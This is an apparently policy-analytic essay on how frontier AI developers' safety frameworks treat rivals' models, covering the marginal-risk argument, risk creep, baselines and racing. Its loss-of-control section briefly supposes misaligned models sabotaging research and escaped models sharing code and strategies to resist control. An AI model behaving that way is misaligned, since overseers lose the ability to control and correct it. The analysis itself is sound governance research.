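The duty to match a better safeguard applies more widely than the promises of delay. A single competitor can trigger it, and the models involved do not have to be highly capable. If a rival developed a filter that caught far more attempts to extract weapons advice, Anthropic would have to try to match that filter's performance on the models it sells today, as long as it could do so at a similar cost. It could keep selling those models while it worked on the filter.

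### What Appendix A leaves out

The most important case that Anthropic's two promises of delay omit is a close race in which at least one capable competitor has weak safeguards. Neither promise applies then, because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic itself describes this situation as a reason for the rewrite, and it is arguably the one in which a new highly capable model would be most worrying. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is behind a careless leader, either.

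Biological and chemical weapons are a less obvious gap. Both promises of delay cover only highly capable models, so a model that could not yet automate AI research could help design a new pandemic agent without triggering either promise, even if Anthropic had a large lead. Anthropic would still have its own plan for such a model, but that plan falls short of the industry-wide standard, and Appendix A would not require Anthropic to delay until it met that standard.

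Uncertainty about rivals also leaves Anthropic free to continue. It expects such cases to be common and says it will use its best judgement.

Anthropic can also pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if its policy does not require it. It said so in April 2026, after readers questioned the wording of version 3.0, and called this a clarification because it had always been free to pause. In version 3.4, Anthropic goes a little further and says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer in cases that Appendix A does not cover. This is a useful public statement of intent, and employees could hold their managers to it in an argument. But Anthropic does not say what would lead it to pause, so it could consider a pause, reject it and still have followed its policy.

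### How Anthropic can justify going ahead on marginal risk

If Anthropic continues in one of these uncovered situations, it may want to argue that its model adds little to an existing danger. Under the 2024 footnote, it would have used this argument to lower a requirement. Since the rewrite, it makes the argument in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers from its models.

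Every Risk Report must contain some information that would make it harder for Anthropic to obscure the risk from a model by arguing that other developers' models pose similar risks. For each type of threat, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds in its recommendations for the industry and, where relevant, whether its safeguards meet the recommended standard. If it believes that a model poses a significant absolute risk, it must acknowledge this, even if the model adds relatively little to the risk from other developers' models.

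Further duties apply if Anthropic concludes that systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry, and if it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must then disclose:

- what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, for both current and future models;
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
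- what benefits, if any, would come from keeping its existing models or advancing further, including benefits to safety research and policy;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The last of these continues the 2024 promise to lobby for regulation in a different form. Anthropic now has to describe whatever effort it made, instead of committing to invest significantly in that effort.

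The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. OpenAI's clause leaves the decision to its chief executive unless the board intervenes.

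Anthropic must make the extra disclosures when it relies "partly" on marginal risk, but it needs the additional approval only when that argument plays a major role. Anthropic does not say who decides how large the role is. If the chief executive decides, he can influence whether he needs anyone else's consent. Anthropic must arrange outside review only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report both covers highly capable models and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

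Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the approval rule mentions only Risk Reports. It is unclear whether the board and the Trust would have to approve a marginal-risk argument before such a release or could wait months, until the next full report.

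Anthropic also sets no limit on how much marginal risk is acceptable, and it doesn't promise, as OpenAI does, to stay more protective than the rival. It defines the argument as one that takes account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but whether a rival's risk is unavoidable can depend partly on what Anthropic does. A competitor rushing to catch up with Anthropic might slow down if Anthropic did. A report that treated the competitor's pace as fixed would then understate the effect of Anthropic's decision.

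In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it gave as a reason for the rewrite had still not arisen. This suggests, but does not prove, that it had not yet had much need for the marginal-risk argument. Outsiders can check each Risk Report for the four disclosures, unless Anthropic has removed them to protect trade secrets or for legal or security reasons. Since version 3.4, it has had to disclose the existence of each removal.

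### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise to pause?

Karnofsky defends the rewrite by saying that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments. This fits the 2024 and 2025 policies much better than the 2023 policy. The board could always amend the policy, but in the 2023 version Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental and specifically ruled out lowering its standards because of rivals' models. It also wrote "We commit to pause training", so readers who thought it had promised to pause were relying on explicit wording.

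Anthropic's own account of the earlier policy also seems to conflict with Karnofsky's. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic says that the previous version committed it to reducing absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is accurate for the main text but leaves out the footnote, which had made an allowance for competitors' conduct for sixteen months. The two accounts are compatible if the footnote was a warning that Anthropic might change its commitment, rather than part of the commitment itself. On that reading, Anthropic gave fair notice but acted before any rival had put it in the position it had warned about.

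The better defence of the rewrite is that an honest, limited promise is better than an ambitious one the company expects to break. Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the higher safety levels, when it could explain its reasons without a finished model waiting for release. Had it kept the old wording, it might later have had to choose between openly breaking the policy and conveniently finding that its model was just below the threshold.

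Anthropic's record under the old policy is the main evidence on the other side. Anthropic says the requirement to meet ASL-3 pushed it to develop better filters for weapons-related content, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. It introduced the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without waiting for its competitors, at what it calls a reasonable cost. All this happened while Anthropic was publicly committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind. The record shows that a one-sided commitment can work when the safeguards can be met at reasonable cost. Whether the commitment would have survived a pause of a year or more is unknown, because Anthropic changed the policy before that was tested.

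The rewrite only partly removes the motives for understating risk that worried Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI. For weapons-related thresholds, Anthropic can now admit that a model is dangerous without automatically having to stop, but for AI research, calling a model highly capable could still trigger a delay. Anthropic also still stands to gain from understating its contribution whenever it relies on marginal risk. The policy's best protection against this is probably the requirement for the Trust's approval, which the executives who want to release a model cannot give themselves. The strength of that protection depends on how independently the Trust acts when a delay would be very expensive.

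The rewrite's biggest change was to what Anthropic must do when it is uncertain. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and add the corresponding safeguards. Under Appendix A, Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, so it can proceed when it is unsure about them. It will often be unsure, because developers reveal little about their unreleased models.

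## What do other developers' frameworks say about rivals?

Unlike OpenAI, which has a separate clause on careless rivals, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft consider other companies' models earlier, when they rate how dangerous their own model is or decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders will find such a comparison harder to notice than an open adjustment, because the company can conclude that a requirement does not apply to its model, or that the model already meets it, without lowering the requirement.

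### Google DeepMind's test of acceptable risk

Google DeepMind warns in the overview of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly. Its own adoption of them would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This sentence explains a limit on what one company can achieve, and competitors could even read it as an appeal to join in. It does not permit Google DeepMind to drop a safeguard. The framework permits that later, in its rules for deciding which risks to accept.

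Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It measures the misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release cannot change them. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. It may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models can do. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

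Google DeepMind's rule resembles the assessment under section 4.2 of OpenAI's framework more than the express permission in section 4.3. Google DeepMind does not have to rigorously confirm a rival's conduct or announce that a rival's model influenced its decision. One of its examples involves a rival with less effective safeguards than its own, but the rule does not make this a condition. The rule is narrower than OpenAI's in one respect, because it counts only publicly available models. A model that a rival has trained but not released would not help Google DeepMind justify a release.

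Google DeepMind has a separate rule for the security of the model's weights, which recommends a security level on RAND's scale for each threshold. For biological and cyber misuse, it recommends the second level with additions, such as dedicated teams to detect insider threats. But the company can accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the careless rival, whereas Google DeepMind could meet its own test by matching the security of a similar model. The rule does not specify which similar models to use for the comparison, so the company could choose one with poor security.

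There is a reasonable case for some flexibility, because a thief gains little by stealing Google's model if anyone can download an equally capable open-weight one. Google DeepMind gives a version of this reason when it says it may adjust a recommended security level if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. It adds that its recommendations would have "limited social utility" unless the entire field applied them, which makes the warning in the overview part of the case for lowering a safeguard.

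Google DeepMind treats AI that can speed up or automate AI research differently. The factors it may consider when deciding whether to deploy such a model do not include rivals' models. The company does not explain why, but a poorly supervised model elsewhere would not make Google's own model easier to control. Rivals still matter in its security recommendations for these models. For a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, it recommends RAND's fourth security level but stresses that the whole field must adopt it.

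At Google DeepMind, an unnamed "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company aims to inform governments if a model at a Critical Capability Level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but this notice would cover the danger and not the company's reasons for accepting it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online commentary, judges the April 2026 revision an improvement overall but calls its governance section thin. It says the company still relies on its own judgement with limited outside accountability, and notes that Google DeepMind published this revision, unlike the earlier ones, without a press release.

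### How Meta's word "uniquely" made rivals count

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* originally based its risk thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Rivals' models could therefore affect whether Meta's model met a threshold, before Meta had chosen any safeguards. Meta now defines a uniquely enabling model as one that is an essential controlling factor in the outcome.

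If a rival releases a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and Meta then trains an equally capable one, Meta could conclude that its own model does not uniquely enable the attack because attackers can already use the rival's. Meta's model would then fall below the threshold, even though an identical model would have crossed it before the rival's release. On this reading, the model would not need the safeguards that crossing the threshold requires, so Meta would not have to show that it had kept better safeguards than the rival.

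The scope of Meta's old framework also depended on competitors. According to the change log in its April 2026 replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the old framework defined frontier AI as models that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. A Meta model that only equalled a rival's best would not have met that definition.

Meta has now removed most of this dependence. Its main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to an attack, meaning that it would be a material factor. Two companies' models can both be material factors, so a rival's release no longer exempts Meta's model. The new framework also covers models likely to be as advanced as one Meta has already found dangerous, and any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, regardless of what rivals have built.

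In the same revision, Meta softened the consequences of reaching a threshold. It changed the measure for its Critical threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for its High threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The first change is smaller than it sounds, because Meta had promised to stop development only if it could not mitigate the risk. Even so, more models can now reach the thresholds, and Meta can proceed with any of them if it shows that its safeguards reduce the risk to what it calls moderate or lower.

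Rivals' models can still affect Meta's ratings in two ways. First, one of the two routes to the Critical threshold still includes the word "uniquely", so a model might not qualify by that route if a rival offers the same ability. It would probably still be rated High, so Meta would need safeguards before releasing it, but not before developing it further.

The second way is through uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Meta compares people who use its model with a control group that has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Suppose, to use invented figures, that volunteers complete 10 per cent of a difficult laboratory procedure using textbooks and the internet, 40 per cent with a rival's model as well, and 45 per cent with Meta's. Meta's model adds 35 percentage points over no AI but only 5 over the rival's model, so a study that uses the second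 comparison could make a dangerous model look harmless.

However, uplift studies are only one of Meta's tests, and others do not depend on rivals. For instance, Meta compares models with human experts and judges some cyberattacks by whether they would be much cheaper or faster than they would be without frontier AI. Like OpenAI, Meta lists only "net new" harms, which require AI, so a rival's model cannot remove a harm from the list.

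Meta also makes comparisons with competitors easier to check. For each frontier model, it chooses a "reference class" of comparable models, which can include other companies' products. Meta promises to publish test results for these models alongside its own, including how often they refuse harmful requests. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind makes a similar promise in its provisions on rivals. Refusal tests reveal little about a rival's monitoring or security, but they would give outsiders some evidence to dispute a claim that a competitor was careless.

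### Microsoft's comparison with open-weight models

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also takes other developers' models into account when rating a model, although it has never used a test of uniqueness. Microsoft rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical before adding safeguards, and considers how much the model adds to the tools and information already available, "including currently available open-weights models".

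Microsoft gives a model a high rating for biological weapons if it gives a moderately skilled person meaningful help in developing and delivering a known weapon. If a free open-weight model already gives the same help, Microsoft could decide that its model adds little and rate it medium. A medium rating allows release under the company's ordinary rules for responsible AI, without the further review and stronger safeguards that a high rating requires. The comparison is one part of a broader assessment, and Microsoft does not say how much weight it carries. But because the baseline is whatever is "currently available", each new open-weight release can make the same capability look less dangerous.

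Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, and it makes no exception for cases where competitors are careless. But the promise would have little effect on a model whose risk rating had already been lowered to medium, partly because of a rival open-weight model. Senior executives or their delegates make the final decision on deployment. Microsoft publishes the rating and relevant test results, but does not specifically promise to explain how other companies' models affected them.

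### Developers without such a provision

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) contains no provision on other developers' conduct. The company promises to proceed only if it finds a model's risks acceptable, after considering the scale and probability of harm and whether its safeguards are sufficient. This is not the same as a promise to ignore rivals. xAI does not say whether it measures the probability of harm from its model alone or only the increase over what existing models already cause, so it could compare itself with competitors without departing from its framework.

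The central commitment in Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, as METR quotes it, depends only on Amazon's own models. When tests show that a model has crossed one of the company's critical thresholds, Amazon's developers will apply appropriate safeguards.

Most leading Chinese developers had not published a comparable framework by late 2025, though the Shanghai AI Lab had. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of a comparison of eight developers, named frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, listed 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, among the developers that had signed the Seoul commitments but not published a framework.

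Without a framework to examine, it would be harder for OpenAI to show that a Chinese competitor's protection is worse than its own, or for Anthropic to show that all its close competitors are careful.

### How common are these provisions, and which way do they work?

METR's December 2025 comparison covers twelve frameworks and nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and outside oversight. None of the nine concerns competitors, so the comparison does not directly show how common provisions on rivals are. METR finds conditions for halting development in eight of the frameworks and for halting deployment in nine. These figures can make the promises look firmer than they are, because both totals include OpenAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's version 2.2, in which the companies reserved the right to lower their safeguards because of a rival.

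Williams and colleagues' count of at least six frameworks out of thirteen is therefore a better guide, but they made it before Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI revised their frameworks. Of these five companies, all except xAI now have a provision that lets other developers' models affect their decisions, as does OpenAI.

Most of these provisions can only lower safeguards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft may all require less of themselves because of a rival's model, but none of their provisions on rivals makes them do more when a competitor develops something better. Google DeepMind's assessment, unlike OpenAI's section 4.3, is partly self-correcting, because a rival that improved its safeguards would weaken the argument for accepting the next release.

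Under Meta's framework, rivals' actions can lead to either less caution or more. Existing models can reduce the uplift Meta measures from its own, but Meta also considers incidents involving other companies' models and may revise its safeguards as industry practice changes. Neither provision obliges Meta to match a safer rival. Only Anthropic promises to do that, although it can also use rivals' models to argue that its own adds little risk.

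| Provision | Trigger | What may change | Conditions | Who decides | What the developer discloses | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Required safeguards in the same area | Rigorous confirmation, no meaningful rise in overall risk, and better protection than the rival's | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The adjustment, and information to validate that its safeguards are better | Down |
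| OpenAI, section 4.2 | Other companies' deployments affect the baseline risk | Whether existing safeguards are sufficient | None specific to rivals | As above | Reasoning for major deployments, possibly redacted | Down |
| Anthropic, promises of delay | A clear lead, or strong evidence that all close competitors are careful | Timing of highly capable models | A strong safety argument, or protection equal to competitors' | Anthropic, on its own reading of the evidence | Risk Reports every three to six months | Up |
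| Anthropic, duty to match | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard | Anthropic's own safeguard | Similar or lower cost | As above | As above | Up |
| Anthropic, marginal-risk argument | High absolute risk across the industry | Whether to go ahead despite that risk | Analysis of absolute risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Trust if the argument plays a major role | Comparison with competitors and its effect on the assessment | Down |
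| Google DeepMind, misuse | Similar public models have weaker safeguards | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | None specific to rivals | An internal governance function | No specific disclosure about rivals | Down |
| Google DeepMind, security | Similar models have weaker security | Recommended security level | Security judged adequate, for example because it equals that of similar models | Not named | No specific disclosure about rivals | Down |
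| Meta | Existing models reduce measured uplift or uniqueness; incidents or industry practice change | Risk rating or safeguards | High and Critical models still need safeguards that reduce risk to moderate or lower | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Test results for its own and comparable models | Both |
| Microsoft | Available tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | Risk rating | Part of a broader assessment | Senior executives or their delegates approve deployment | Risk rating and relevant test results | Down |
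| xAI | None | – | – | – | – | – |

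## When does a rival's unsafe model make a developer's own safeguards matter less?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft can all use a rival's model to justify accepting weaker protection on their own. Their reasoning, the marginal-risk argument, has two premises:

1. A rival's model already gives attackers the same dangerous help, without effective safeguards.
2. An attacker turned away by the developer can switch to the rival's model at little cost.

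If both are true, the developer's safeguards prevent little harm, and relaxing them adds little risk. The argument is based on the assumption that the rival's conduct is fixed. Rivals may respond by relaxing their own safeguards, but the argument can fail even if they don't.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models. If such a model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, it adds minimal net risk. The paper recommends comparing new open-weight models with existing tools and with proprietary models. But a proprietary model that could explain how to make a pathogen and reliably refuses to do so gives attackers nothing. The first premise therefore requires that the rival's model is capable and that its safeguards fail.

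### Misuse: attackers can go elsewhere

Protection against misuse can depend on the least safe model, just as a low-lying island's protection from flooding depends on the lowest point of its dike. Raising any other stretch of the dike doesn't keep the water out. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with coining the term "weakest link" for this situation in 1983. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to his original paper, gives the formula as X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), where each x is one person's contribution and X is the protection that everyone gets.

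Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts to extract weapons advice and a rival's stop 40 per cent. (These figures, like those in the worked examples below, are invented.) If attackers can choose freely between two equally capable models, they will use the rival's, and society gets only 40 per cent protection. That level stays the same whether the developer improves its safeguards to 99 per cent or weakens them to 45. If it weakens them to 30, however, attackers will switch to its model and protection will fall to 30 per cent, so the weakest-link formula can justify coming down to a rival's level but not going below it.

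The economist Varian applied the same formula to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. He found that someone who takes a less careful partner's effort as given does best to match it, because extra effort costs money without making the system more reliable.

The formula assumes that every attacker finds the weakest model and can use it equally well. A slightly more general version shows what happens otherwise. Let A be the absolute risk from the developer's unprotected model, s the share of its would-be attackers who would switch to the rival if turned away, and q the usefulness of the rival's model to them, from 0 for useless to 1 for just as good. If the developer's safeguards would stop everyone, removing them adds a risk of

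M = A × (1 − s × q).

With an absolute risk of 2 per cent a year, as in the earlier invented example, the formula gives these results:

| Attackers who would switch | Usefulness of the rival's model | Risk added by removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | None |
| 90% | 100% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 60% | 100% | 0.8 points |
| 90% | 50% | 1.1 points |
| 60% | 50% | 1.4 points |

The marginal risk in the earlier example is therefore 0.2 points only if nine in ten attackers switch to the rival's model and it helps them just as much. If the rival's model is half as useful, the developer's safeguards still prevent more than half of the harm they would prevent if the rival did not exist.

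Williams and colleagues doubt that the conditions for easy substitution usually hold. Attackers may not know which model is most dangerous, and may try a famous one first even if it is less capable. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a hosted product to an open-weight model can be harder because the attacker needs suitable computers and some technical skill. Williams and colleagues think it even less likely that a second unprotected model would give an attacker no extra help. If the rival's model is good at planning an attack and the developer's is better at solving laboratory problems, an attacker could use both, and the formula above would understate the added risk.

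A rival can also fix or withdraw a hosted model. Suppose it does so after three months, and the developer that relaxed its safeguards needs another three months to restore them. In the first three months, the relaxation adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk, a quarter of the yearly figure of 0.2. In the next three, it adds 0.5 points because attackers have only the developer's model. Restoring safeguards slowly can add ten times as much risk as relaxing them did while the rival's model was available. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework does not require the company to restore them.

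The argument that a rival's unsafe model makes a developer's own safeguards matter less is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight, well known, cheap to run and as capable as the developer's. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. How often all these conditions are met depends on how far open-weight models are behind the leading models in capability.

Even then, a correct judgement about each developer can be misleading about all of them together. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without its contribution, so each owner's marginal risk is zero, even though the five together caused the disease. Some courts would hold each owner liable anyway. Five developers with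 equally unprotected models could make the same excuse, and each would be right about its own model as long as the other four stayed on the market.

### Loss of control: each model adds its own danger

OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users who exploit a model and misaligned models that cause harm autonomously. The marginal-risk argument is much weaker for misaligned models, because there is no attacker who could switch to a rival's model. If a rival's model sabotages the rival's own research, the developer's model is no less likely to do the same to the developer.

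If developers' models have independent chances p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of causing a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of control. A second such model roughly doubles the chance of at least one loss of control, to 1.99 per cent. With five such models, the chance is 4.9 per cent.

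Suppose one of the five developers improves its safeguards, cutting its model's risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The total risk falls from 4.9 to about 4.04 per cent, a reduction of 0.86 percentage points. Without rivals, the reduction would have been 0.9 points. The four careless rivals therefore reduce the safeguard's value by only about 4 per cent, whereas in the misuse case a single careless rival could eliminate it. Here each model can cause harm by itself, so making one safer helps even if the others stay unsafe.

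A rival's unsafe model makes a developer's own safeguards matter much less only if the danger from rivals is already enormous. A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* imagined three developers, each with an 80 per cent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first AI built has a 10 per cent chance of being safe, and if it is safe, it prevents any later disaster. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4 per cent with two developers and 89.28 per cent with three, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. The arithmetic is right, but a company that relied on it would have to argue that its model is acceptable because everyone would probably be killed even without it.

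Failures may also be linked. As the post notes, developers build their models with similar technology, so a hidden flaw in one may be present in all. If five models, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure, would either all fail or all work safely, the chance of at least one failure is 1 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent if they failed independently. One developer's safeguards would do little to reduce that chance, because the other four models would still fail.

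That supports the marginal-risk argument, but mainly for harms so large that a second failure could hardly make things worse. For smaller harms, such as a model breaking into another company's network, the number of failures also matters. If five models each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the average number of failures is 0.05, whether or not the failures are linked, and each developer can remove its own 0.01. Williams and colleagues also worry that several escaped models could exchange code and strategies, which would make them harder to control than a single model.

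Harm from ordinary accidents adds up in a similar way. Williams and colleagues expect the harm from bad health advice, or from a chatbot that worsens a user's mental illness, to grow with the number of people exposed. A developer's safeguards can therefore still reduce the total harm by protecting its own customers, even if a rival's model gives bad advice to others.

Research on dangerous viruses carries both kinds of risk. Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity experts sometimes regard the added risk of one more laboratory as fairly low if several already work with the same virus, although strict regulation applies to all of them. That view makes sense for theft, since a thief can choose among laboratories, but less sense for accidental leaks. The forum post uses the example of a laboratory with a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic to question whether a second, equally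 careless laboratory would make the first one's conduct acceptable. Over a year, one such laboratory has an 11.4 per cent chance of starting a pandemic, and two independent ones have a 21.4 per cent chance between them.

This distinction supports Google DeepMind's choice to leave rivals' models out of its deployment test for AI that can automate AI research. OpenAI's section 4.3 makes no such exception for AI self-improvement, but a rival's carelessness would do little to help OpenAI meet the clause's limit on overall risk in that area.

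### Five small steps from 2 to 3.5 per cent

Suppose that the models already available create a 2 per cent chance each year of a serious attack, and that five developers then release new models with weak safeguards. Each new model reaches a few attackers who would not have used the others, or gives attackers slightly more help, adding 0.3 percentage points to the risk. Each developer regards any increase under 0.5 points as immaterial, but together the five releases raise the annual risk from 2 to 3.5 per cent.

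All five developers have measured their own contribution correctly and kept to their own limit, yet the risk has risen by three-quarters. If a single company had proposed to add those 1.5 points at once, the increase would have been three times the limit. Measuring each increase as a percentage of the existing risk would make the problem harder to see, because the first would be 15 per cent and the last only 9 per cent.

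The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this "risk creep" in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. Williams and colleagues compare it to the frog that fails to notice the water heating up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the same comparison and warns that because developers use different, shifting baselines, absolute risk could rise across the industry unnoticed.

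A single developer can produce the same effect by releasing smaller improvements more often. *marginal risk is bs* suggests that a limit on the rate of increase would deal with this, but its author had not seen anyone propose one. Even a limit on each company's rate would not account for the number of companies. If the five developers each added 0.3 percentage points twice a year, the risk would rise from 2 per cent to 5 per cent in a year.

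Imprecise tests make the problem worse. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to identify at least every "substantial" increase in marginal risk, which it defines as "something greater than detectable". A developer whose tests could not detect a change of 0.3 points would allow every step in the example. The same paper warns that marginal risk can become a slippery slope, with developers accepting progressively more dangerous models.

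Someone has to keep track of the total across the steps, and a developer that assesses only its own next model has no reason to do so. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper, recommends that developers be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. That would be difficult for a company acting alone, which in the example controls only 0.3 of the 3.5 points.

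### The tools of 2021 or today's models?

The same workshop paper distinguishes two baselines. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers do not consistently specify in their frameworks which baseline they use.

The choice of baseline can change whether a model passes. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack was 0.5 per cent with the tools of 2021 and is now 2 per cent because a rival has released an unprotected model. A developer has a similar model and will not release anything that adds more than 1 percentage point to the risk. Added to the tools of 2021 alone, its model would raise the risk from 0.5 to 2 per cent, an increase of 1.5 points, so it fails. It passes if the baseline is today's world, where it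 would raise the risk from 2 to 2.3 per cent, an increase of 0.3 points.

Under the post-AI baseline, the order of release matters. The rival's model would have failed the test because nothing like it was available at the time. Once the rival released it anyway, every developer that followed with an equally dangerous model faced an easier test.

Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, like OpenAI's High threshold for biology, has a fixed baseline. It compares what a well-funded team could do with the model to what the same team could do with the best AI models of 2023. Even so, either company can recognise that a model is dangerous and decide, because of current rivals, that its own contribution to the danger is small enough to accept.

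People who endorse "marginal risk" may therefore mean different things. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society is used to from earlier technologies, such as search engines. That recommendation does not support a developer that wants to compare its model with a careless rival's.

There are good reasons not to fix the baseline forever. The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a developer may be unable to keep to an old standard if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Better vaccines, for instance, could make a model less dangerous than it would have been in 2021, and a test that ignored them would overstate the risk. But a developer can account for better vaccines without treating a competitor's negligence as part of the baseline.

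*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* gives the clearest reason for leaving that negligence out. Unsafe models that can cause significant harm are already widespread, so a comparison with every available model would make almost any new one look acceptable. European transport regulators require a new transport system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, a rule that Williams and colleagues cite as an established use of marginal risk. This is stricter than the marginal-risk argument for AI models, which uses the worst model an attacker can easily use as the baseline.

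*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also bases its recommendations on a comparison with other models, with the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below them. As closed models improve, an open-weight model with the same dangerous abilities would need less scrutiny, even if society had become no better at defending itself. The paper acknowledges that a comparison at the time of release cannot determine how much harm will follow.

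A fixed baseline also does not solve the problem of risk adding up across models. Suppose five models would each add 0.9 points to the 2021 level of risk, so that each stays under a limit of 1 point. If the danger is misuse and attackers can switch freely between models, the five together add little more than 0.9 points, because the same attackers are choosing among them. If the danger is that the models go wrong independently, the total is close to 4.5 points. A fixed baseline can therefore keep the total risk from misuse roughly within the limit, but doing the same for loss of control also requires counting the models.

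### What strict safeguards cost defenders

The calculations so far have left out the harm that safeguards can do. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the biological abilities that help researchers discover drugs can also make weapons easier to build. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about pathogens will therefore also block some from vaccine researchers, and a model that refuses to look for software flaws is less useful to the people who repair them.

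The marginal-risk argument is most persuasive when most attackers can use an equally capable open-weight model, because the developer's filter then stops few of them but still hinders every legitimate user. The argument is even stronger in cybersecurity, where defenders may urgently need a good model to find flaws before attackers with an unprotected model do. A developer could relax its safeguards for this reason even if it faced no commercial competition.

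However, a developer can often help defenders without relaxing its safeguards for everyone. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters that screen for weapons-related content, and OpenAI lists trust-based access among its possible safeguards. OpenAI also says that reducing risk generally does not require reducing a model's capability. So giving more vetted defenders access is usually a better response to a rival's unsafe model than removing a filter altogether.

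A large laboratory will find it easier to pass vetting than a student or a volunteer who maintains free software. For students and volunteers like these, a developer might reasonably relax a filter on ordinary bug-finding once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This reasoning does not apply to safeguards against the model itself, such as monitoring it for sabotage inside the company, because removing them would not help outside defenders.

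## Do these clauses restrain a race or feed it?

The marginal-risk argument treats a rival's conduct as fixed, but a rival can read a developer's framework and change its behaviour. If a rival knows that OpenAI may respond to weak safeguards elsewhere by weakening its own, the rival may decide that cutting corners isn't worth it. Or it may conclude that OpenAI is about to weaken its safeguards and that it should do the same. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on what developers gain by weakening safeguards and how accurately they judge one another.

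### Why racing teams cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

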